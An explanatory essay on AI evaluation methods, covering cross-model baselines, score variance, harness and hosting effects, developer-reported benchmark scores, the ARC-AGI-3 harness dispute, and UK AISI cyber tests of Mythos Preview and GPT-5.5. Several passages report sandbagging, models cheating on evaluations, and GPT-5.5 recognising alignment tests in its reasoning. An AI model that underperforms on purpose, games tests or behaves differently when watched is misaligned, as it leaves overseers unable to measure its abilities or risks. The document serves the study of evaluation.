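# What evaluators gain from comparing many AI models rather than auditing one

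## What one model's test result leaves open

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do and how safely they behave. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A common form of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of questions the model got right. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model. Governments and customers also use them, for example to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

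Several kinds of organisation evaluate AI models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test some models before release. Nine countries, including these two, and the European Union cooperate on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the network's joint advice to outside testers. Among non-profits, METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, and Epoch AI runs benchmarks on many companies' models with consistent settings. A third-party evaluator is one that is independent of the developer.

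Much third-party work consists of single-model audits, which examine one model, or one company's models, without comparable results from others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside auditors may rerun the developer's tests, review whether the tests measure what they should, check whether the safety conclusions follow from the evidence, or run tests of their own. Each method has known limits. A rerun needs a near-identical version of the model and full details of prompts and scoring, which are often hard to get, and a document review will miss errors that appear only when the test runs. Even a perfect single-model audit would lack a cross-model baseline, the results of many models on the same tests, which an evaluator needs to judge what is normal for a new model.

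Published scores are a poor substitute for testing several models, because developers often report different benchmarks. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their model releases during 2025. Of these, 38.5% appeared in just one release, and 63.2% were used by only one developer each, which leaves no rival's score to compare.

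### The parts of a score

If a model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly, the model may be weak or the questions may be hard. The score also depends on the test harness, which is the software and settings that control the prompts, tools, scoring, and limits on time and tokens (the short units of text that a model reads and writes). Another factor is elicitation, an evaluator's effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Chance also affects the score, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

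Statisticians often write a score as a sum. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a version that adds together an overall average, separate terms for the model, the question and the judge (a second AI model that grades the answers), terms for the ways these interact, and random noise. An evaluator who runs everything once cannot separate the noise from the interactions, and so cannot estimate how large the noise is. Repeated runs solve that problem, but they don't separate the model's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

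One model's results can't separate its ability from the difficulty of the test. Suppose the chance of a right answer depends on *a* − *d*, where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. Raising *a* and every *d* by the same amount changes none of the predictions, so the results fit a strong model on a hard test exactly as well as a weak model on an easy one. Once a second model has answered the same questions, the evaluator can estimate the difference between the two models' abilities, because the difficulties are the same for both, but still can't determine either ability on its own. Miller (2024) similarly concludes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that benchmark scores in general make sense mainly in relation to other models' scores.

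NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, shows how comparing many models helps in practice. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, estimated model abilities and question difficulties together from the results of 22 frontier models. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 hard science questions, the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for these models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty NIST measured. The labels would therefore be little help to an auditor who tested a single model and saw it do badly in chemistry. The auditor could not tell whether the low score came from hard questions or from a gap in the model's knowledge or a deliberate failure.

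Other models help in this way only if they are tested under the same conditions, which are easy to get wrong. A score can change with the harness or the computing resources available during the test. When Anthropic gave one Claude model more computing resources but kept the harness and tasks the same, its success rate rose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that the same model can perform differently depending on which company's servers run it.

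Judges are a further source of error, and on some tests the largest. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, broke down the uncertainty in the average score on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of it, and disagreement between judges over particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty. Standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety and political-ideology examples. Adding questions makes this worse, because it shrinks the error bars but not the error from relying on one judge.

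A harsh judge does little damage to a comparison if it is equally harsh to every model, but a preference for one model's style can bias the comparison. Asking more questions doesn't remove that bias, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out, and the only way to fix it is to use more judges.

### Two models on the same questions

Comparison also reduces the part of the error that comes from the choice of questions. For two scores A and B, the variance of the difference is

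Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The variances measure how much each score would change if the evaluator drew a new set of similar questions, and the covariance measures how much the two scores would change together. If both models tend to fail on the same questions, the covariance is positive, and the difference between their scores can be more certain than either score.

In an invented example, two models answer the same 500 questions, and A gets 80% right and B 76%. The standard error of a percentage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.79 points for A and 1.91 for B. An analyst who has only the two percentages must assume they are independent, which makes the standard error of the gap √(1.79² + 1.91²), or 2.62 points. The 4-point lead is then about 1.5 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 9 points.

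Suppose instead that the analyst has the answers question by question, and that right answers correlate at 0.6 between the models. The covariance term lowers the variance of the difference by 2 × 0.6 × 1.79 × 1.91. The standard error falls to 1.66 points, so the same lead is now about 2.4 standard errors, with an interval from a little under 1 point to a little over 7. At this correlation, only one model is right on about 70 of the 500 questions: A on 45 and B on 25. If their answers were independent, that number would be about 172, with A right on 96 and B on 76. A leads by 20 questions in both cases, but a 96 to 76 split is far more likely to arise by chance than a 45 to 25 split.

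A correlation of 0.6 is a little high. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation near 0.5, which would put the lead in the example at about 2.2 standard errors. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points before an unpaired test detects the gap. Pairing the answers reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

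None of this explains why A is ahead. If the test harness suits A better than B, pairing will make a misleading gap look more certain. An evaluator comparing dozens of models will also find some gaps that are due to chance, since about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models passes the conventional significance threshold.

### What a comparison could expose

The broadest kind of finding to look for is an anomaly, a result far from what an evaluator would predict from the model's other scores and other models' scores. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. For example, a model might match its rivals in mathematics, coding and general biology but score 25 points below the prediction in virology. That result is an anomaly whatever its cause, and so is one 25 points above the prediction.

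One possible cause of a low result is sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on a test, either by the model or arranged by its developer. Selective sandbagging should leave negative residuals where a high score has unwelcome consequences, such as on tests of dangerous abilities that could delay a release, and ordinary scores elsewhere. The gap might also close when the evaluator changes the prompts or trains the model further. A model that underperformed evenly on every test would have no unusual residuals and would look like a weaker model.

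An inflated claim is a published statement of a model's ability or safety that a comparable independent test does not support. A developer's ability score well above the evaluator's own can be a sign of inflation, but it could equally mean that the evaluator's harness lowered the model's score. Inflation becomes a serious suspicion when the same evaluator, using the same harness, gets results close to other developers' published scores. Epoch AI has checked GPQA-Diamond scores this way. A developer that wants to show a model is harmless benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so an inflated safety claim and sandbagging by the developer can look identical to an outsider.

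Innocent faults produce similar results. A model may refuse to answer, a missing file may make a task impossible, or a server may run the model in a degraded form. High scores can come from contamination, where the test's answers were in the training data, or from cheating, where the model reaches the test's goal by an action that is out of scope or against the rules. To catch degraded servers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible, but in a single-model audit the developer's score may be the only one available. If evaluators adjust the test until it agrees with that score, they can no longer find out whether the score was inflated.

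### What kind of claim a test can support

How much an evaluator needs to compare models depends on the claim they want to support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) divides claims into capability elicitation, safeguard performance and comparison, and recommends different evidence for each.

Capability elicitation tests what a model can do with the best available setup. The evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, and should report them and the cost. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the result is a lower bound on the model's capability. In UK AISI's cyberattack tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

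A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections withstand attack. Its report should describe the exact safeguards, the attack and the attackers' budget, and the attack should be the strongest credible one. When UK AISI's specialists attacked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, they built a custom harness that kept a successful bypass working over many turns of conversation. If they had tried only simple prompts, their results could have supported only a much narrower claim.

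A comparison claim is a claim that one system outperforms another under equivalent conditions. The evaluator must keep tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and must either use the same harness for both systems or pick harnesses from a small set chosen beforehand. For example, when METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup.

Eliciting each model's best performance conflicts with comparing models under the same conditions. A shared harness may lack a feature that one model needs, while tuning the harness to each model makes direct comparison difficult and, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns, risks optimising for the test itself. The International Network's answer is to keep scoring identical in every case and standardise prompts and settings to the extent that suits the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to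 know both a model's limits and its rank may have to test it twice. OpenAI suggests its own open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness. It is a reasonable minimum for testing OpenAI's models, but it is less clearly neutral when used to test competitors' models.

OpenAI's scheme does not cover claims about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue goals its developer did not intend. A model's sandbagging is partly a form of misalignment, so the scheme does not establish what evidence would prove that a model is sandbagging.

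### The case for depth

A critic can object that comparing models means comparing their outputs, which may never reveal the most important facts about an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for audits that examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and that include interviews with staff. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, a company can do harm with a model that it uses only internally, and tests of its public products would miss this.

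The argument is strong, and it applies to sandbagging and inflated claims. Training records could show that a benchmark's answers were in the training data, or that the developer taught the model to fail a test of dangerous abilities. An employee could tell an auditor about an unfavourable result that the company left out of its report. Comparing the model's scores with those of a hundred other models could at most lead an evaluator to suspect these things.

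Even without access to the company's files, an evaluator can learn a lot by examining how a model got its score. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, placed GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. But when Apollo read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces while working, 52% of the samples contained at least moderate signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition.

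Few evaluators can currently audit a model in much more depth. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and mostly did one-off assessments. The two highest of the group's four proposed levels of assurance are not yet feasible. Even a deeper audit would need a baseline for comparison. Apollo's control shows that the test situation caused the difference in GPT-5.5's results, but an auditor who had seen only that model could not say whether 52% is unusual for a frontier model.

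## Developers' published scores re-run under common conditions

The simplest check on a developer's published score is to run the same benchmark on the same model again. Epoch AI did this for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It took eight developers with models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared the published score of the best model it had tested from each with its own score. The scores agreed closely.

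| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
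| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column comes from a one-sample z-test, which treats Epoch's score as the true one and measures how many standard errors away the published score lies:

z = (published score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

None of the eight values is close to the conventional threshold of 1.96 in either direction. The largest, for Llama and Mistral, have a p-value of 0.32.

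Six of the published scores are higher than Epoch's and two are lower. One of the lower two is for Mistral, which published no GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without it, six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's. Chance alone would put at least six of seven on the same side about one time in eight, and the average gap is only 1.1 points.

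The test could still miss modestly inflated scores. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a published score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the test to flag it. Because Epoch and the developers used the same questions, a paired comparison could detect smaller differences, but it would require the developers' answers to each question.

Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement of scores is rare. That is reasonable for GPQA-Diamond, but scores on this benchmark are unusually easy to reproduce because it has fixed questions with four options each and needs no tools.

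### How the set-up moves a score

Even on GPQA-Diamond, evaluators have choices to make, starting with the prompt template, the standard text that surrounds each question. Epoch AI looked at four public code libraries that run the benchmark and found a different template in each. Some templates tell the model to think step by step, while others only tell it how to format the answer.

The libraries also differ in their sampling settings. The main one is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. One library uses 0 by default, two use 0.5 and one uses 1. Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights, and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much between runs with identical settings.

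The number of attempts can matter more, depending on how the evaluator combines them. Suppose a model solves a problem on 60% of its tries, and the tries are independent. Averaging five tries leaves the expected score at 60% but makes the measured score less noisy. If the evaluator counts the problem as solved when at least three of the five tries succeed, the expected score rises to 68%. The same rule lowers the score on problems the model usually gets wrong, so a 40% success rate becomes 32%. If one success in five is enough, the 60% rises to 99%. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 tries for its o1 model and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it seems to have dropped voting and let the model use tools.

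Tools have their largest effect on agentic benchmarks, where the model works through a task in many steps. The harness determines which tools the model has, such as a command line or a file editor, and what information it receives after each step. Epoch reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Both effects are much larger than any gap in the GPQA table. Epoch also finds that weaker models depend more on the harness, so changing it can alter the gap between two models as well as their scores.

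The token budget also affects scores. An agent uses tokens to read files, try things out and correct mistakes. If it reaches the limit before it finishes, the evaluator normally records a failure, even if the agent would have succeeded with more tokens. UK AISI showed in 2026 that raising these limits changes how capable agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to advance. If newer models make better use of long attempts than older ones do, a limit that was ample two years ago will hide part of their improvement.

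The token budget can also change which model ranks first. Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks with 10 million tokens and 55% with 100 million, while model B solves 45% and 65% at the same two budgets. An evaluator who tests at only one budget will report a clear winner and have no sign that the order reverses at the other.

A score can also depend on which company's software and servers the evaluator uses to reach the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, through MiniMax's own interface than through the one most evaluators use. Epoch found that some companies hosting open models returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. In one case, the intermediary OpenRouter failed to pass the right reasoning setting to Amazon's servers, so gpt-oss performed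 the same at all three reasoning levels.

Hosting faults nearly always lower a model's score, and they are worst for new models, which evaluators are in a hurry to test. An evaluator who scores a newly released open model lower than its developer did should therefore suspect the host before suspecting the developer.

### Changing set-ups and missing settings

Developers also change their set-ups between releases, which makes it hard to compare a company's new model even with its own older ones. By May 2026 Anthropic had used at least four set-ups for SWE-bench Verified:

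- For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it ran 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool.
- For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It seems to have kept this set-up through Opus 4.5, whose score is an average of five trials.
- For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials.
- For Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 it went back to five trials, with reasoning effort at the maximum.

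Running 25 trials instead of five makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. But turning reasoning on can raise the score, so part of the apparent gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may come from that setting.

OpenAI was more consistent. From o3-mini onward it used the same 477 tasks, and where it described its method, it averaged four trials. Epoch says that for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI left out the other 23 tasks because of infrastructure problems. The omission makes OpenAI's scores hard to compare with scores on the full set. A model that solves 70% of the 477 tasks would score 66.8% on all 500 if it failed every missing task and 71.4% if it solved them all. Developers often report leads smaller than this 4.6-point range.

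Readers could allow for such differences if they knew the settings, but they usually can't find them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,843 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked for the minimum information needed to rerun the test, which was the temperature and token limit, plus the harness, plan and limits for agentic tests. At least one item was missing in 96.5% of cases. The token limit was missing in 95.6%, and none of the agentic results came with a plan or limits.

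Developers documented their test settings less fully than third parties did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported on, developers' entries included an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for third parties' entries. The database may somewhat overstate how much is missing, because it collects results automatically from leaderboards and testing software and could miss a setting that a company mentions only in a long PDF.

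Independent checks were scarce too. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had published a score on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%).

That is far more disagreement than Epoch found, but it is weak evidence of inflation. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and repeated runs of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond can differ by that much with the same settings. The count also includes differences in either direction. The disagreement does show that Epoch's result for one simple benchmark is a poor guide to the rest. Reuel and colleagues found that results reported only by the developer were most common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). Agentic scores also depend most on the harness.

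### Two rankings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The score reflects how efficiently the model uses its actions compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Its published results table lists Astra at 100% and Fable at 97.72%.

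Astra's 100% came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, which is meant to treat every company's models alike, Astra scored 70.3% and Fable 79%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave these figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, both from November 2026. Fable's 97.72% very probably came from an adapted harness too, because it is so far above 79%, though the results table does not name the harness used.

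| Scores compared | GPT-6.2 Astra (%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness for both | 70.3 | 79 | Fable by 8.7 points |
| Results table for both | 100 | 97.72 | Astra by 2.3 points |
| Astra adapted, Fable standard | 100 | 79 | Astra by 21 points |
| Astra standard, Fable from the results table | 70.3 | 97.72 | Fable by 27.4 points |

The ranking changes with the harness, even when both models get the same treatment. Fable leads clearly on the standard harness. Astra's 2.3-point lead in the results table is much weaker evidence of a difference, because both models score near the maximum and ARC Prize runs each test only once.

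In September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, journalists made a mistaken comparison similar to those in the last two rows. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9% without mentioning the harness. News reports compared this with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. The technology site TNW later explained the error in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own launch coverage had made it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so the improvement was still very large, but it was about 55 percentage points rather than 92.

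OpenAI had worked out the cause of Sol's low score in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning from one turn to the next and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

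The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* used this result in another mismatched comparison, setting Sol's 38.3% against the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The harnesses differed, and so did the tasks, because Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from a set that ARC Prize does not publish. Even with the same official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

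The September tests show a strong effect of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort for both the standard harness and the adapted one, which let the model keep its earlier work. On the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted one, it was between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium up, and TNW reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. At maximum effort, the adapted runs cost $17,332, against $26,098 for the standard runs. On this benchmark, the model did better when it kept its earlier work and used no extra reasoning than when it reasoned hard and lost most of that work.

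### What a fixed harness measures

OpenAI objects that a fixed harness can understate what some models can do. Its models learned to work with retained reasoning, which customers get in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without it measures a version of the model that few people use. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but the size of the effect supports it.

ARC Prize also had a sound reason for originally using a fixed harness, which was to measure the model's intelligence and exclude the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness made by hand for the purpose, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. In a case like that, the high score mainly reflects what the engineers knew about the game.

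In his response to OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue", since companies offer different settings, but considered it acceptable if the tester reports the settings and the cost.

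Using identical code for every model is easy to verify but doesn't guarantee identical conditions, so the standard harness may not have been equally fair to every model. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the same test software gave the two companies' models different abilities to remember.

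ARC Prize now reports both kinds of run. Under its testing policy, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, and the "Provider Adapter" harness uses the developer's features for managing context. This is the best answer to the objection, because the standard run compares models with the same simple setup and the adapted run is closer to what a customer would get. A large gap between the two, such as Astra's 30 points, also shows that the model depends heavily on its developer's software.

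A best-effort run needs the developer's help, though, and some developers will give more than others. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, written for outside assessors. An evaluator who gets such a guide from one company and nothing from another will probably get closer to the full capabilities of the first company's model. The evaluator should publish what help each developer gave along with the score.

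### A tie on the index and a gap in real work

Re-running benchmarks under common conditions also can't reveal differences in important abilities that the benchmarks don't test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. On the real tasks, Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra, which averaged 65%.

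No model reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. Benchmarks with a single correct answer rarely test for either weakness. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using AI judges to grade such tasks more cheaply.

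The tasks all come from one research organisation, so a bank or a hospital might find a different gap or none. But the 17 points can't come from one developer choosing flattering settings, because Epoch did both the testing and the grading. More likely, the index and the hand-graded tasks measure partly different abilities.

### Common test runners

A proposal from May 2026 would have outside organisations, rather than developers, produce the benchmark scores published with new models. A company would give an organisation access to its new model at least a week before release and say which benchmarks it wanted. The organisation would run them by a standard method, and also with the company's own tools if the company asked. It would commit in advance to publishing the results on launch day. Ideally, these organisations would be non-profits funded by companies, governments and donors, and the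 companies would have no seats on their boards. In the meantime, developers could agree on shared methods, re-test their current and older models, and publish the results in a joint report.

The proposal has a precedent in Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily. At first they attacked the tests as too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times since, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. Financial accounting is another precedent. The United States adopted common accounting principles after the Great Depression, and in 2002 it created a public board to oversee auditors after a series of corporate scandals.

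Re-running developers' tests is more like Euro NCAP's crash testing than financial auditing, because Euro NCAP's staff run the test themselves, while a financial auditor checks figures the company prepared. Euro NCAP may also show that a voluntary scheme can work if good ratings help sales. But a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, while an AI evaluator usually has to reach the model through the developer's servers. This exposes the test questions to the developer and makes it hard to confirm that the tested model is the one customers will get.

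Some of the software needed for these re-runs already exists. UK AISI made its testing framework, Inspect, open source in 2024, and in June 2026 it published more of the software behind its evaluations. An open framework lets several organisations run the same test with the same code, and lets outsiders check the settings, but it can't correct faults on the servers that host a model. AISI has also released a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough, which would help an evaluator with a limited budget.

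ARC Prize already works much like the proposed runners, though it covers only one family of benchmarks. It takes donations from AI companies but publishes the donors' names, and it gives sponsors no say over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff with a personal interest in a company withdraw from decisions about its models. When ARC Prize tests a model before release, it publishes the results within 30 days of the release. An independent academic panel reviews its methods, but not each result.

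Running models under common conditions has also been hard for ARC Prize. According to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it had time to test that model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort, so a week's access may not be enough for a large set of agentic benchmarks. The ARC Prize policy limits a run to $10,000, but the GPT-6 Astra runs described above cost far more. ARC Prize also promises in the policy to label the two harnesses clearly, but the main results table puts Sol's 7.78% from the standard harness and GPT-6's 99.95% from the adapted one in a single ARC-AGI-3 column.

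The proposal's main weakness is that companies would still choose their own benchmarks. Baack and colleagues found that developers mostly highlight different ones, so readers would often have no rival's score to compare, even if a neutral party ran the tests. That party would need to require a core set of benchmarks for every participating company and publish the results, flattering or not. Companies have less reason to volunteer for that, so it would probably take pressure from large customers or governments, which could refuse to buy models without such results.

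## Claude Mythos Preview: one model's leap or an industry trend

Developers may each choose different benchmarks, but UK AISI writes its own cybersecurity tests and gives the same ones to models from many companies. It has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, so it had a baseline when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model showed "a leap" in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and considered it too dangerous to release widely. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing. Those companies used the model to secure their own software.

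The open questions were how far the model was ahead of earlier ones and whether other developers were about to catch up.

### The same tests for two developers

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of narrow tasks (96 by July 2026), each testing a specific skill, such as cryptography or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. "Technical non-expert" tasks need a technical background but little security experience, "apprentice" tasks need one to three years of security experience, "practitioner" tasks need three to ten, and "expert" tasks need more than ten.

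The second kind is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

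These networks are easier to attack than most real ones because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI later found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some solved tasks may also overstate a model's skill.

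The result had two plausible explanations. Anthropic might have found a training method that other developers lacked, in which case the next strong model from a competitor should have scored close to Opus 4.6. If the gains instead came from industry-wide progress in reasoning and coding, a competitor should soon have matched Mythos Preview.

AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish a range, completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that it was comparable to Mythos and already generally available.

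This was good evidence for the second explanation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that if general advances are the cause, the risk of cyberattacks can rise even when developers don't train their models for hacking. GPT-5.5 also reduced what Anthropic could achieve by restricting access. Holding back a model with a unique ability keeps that ability away from attackers, but once a competitor sells a similar model, the main benefit is a short head start for defenders. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse then matter as much as Anthropic's restrictions.

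### How much ten attempts can show

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish the other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The intervals below come from the exact binomial method, which assumes that attempts are independent.

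| Model | Completions of The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview have identical results, but their true completion rates could be far apart. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37 for 6 completions against 3, and 0.21 for 3 against 0. Only the p-value for 6 against 0, which is 0.01, is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

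An evaluator would need about 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. AISI says a full-length run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400, though newer models may cost more.

The average number of steps completed uses more of the data, because it distinguishes a run that nearly succeeded from one that failed at the start. But each step depends on the one before, so a single obstacle can hide what the model could have done afterwards. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. More attempts wouldn't have solved that problem, and they can't show how a model would do on a different network.

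### Seven months ahead of trend

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both models. Epoch built a cybersecurity capability index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model exploits weaknesses. It then fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

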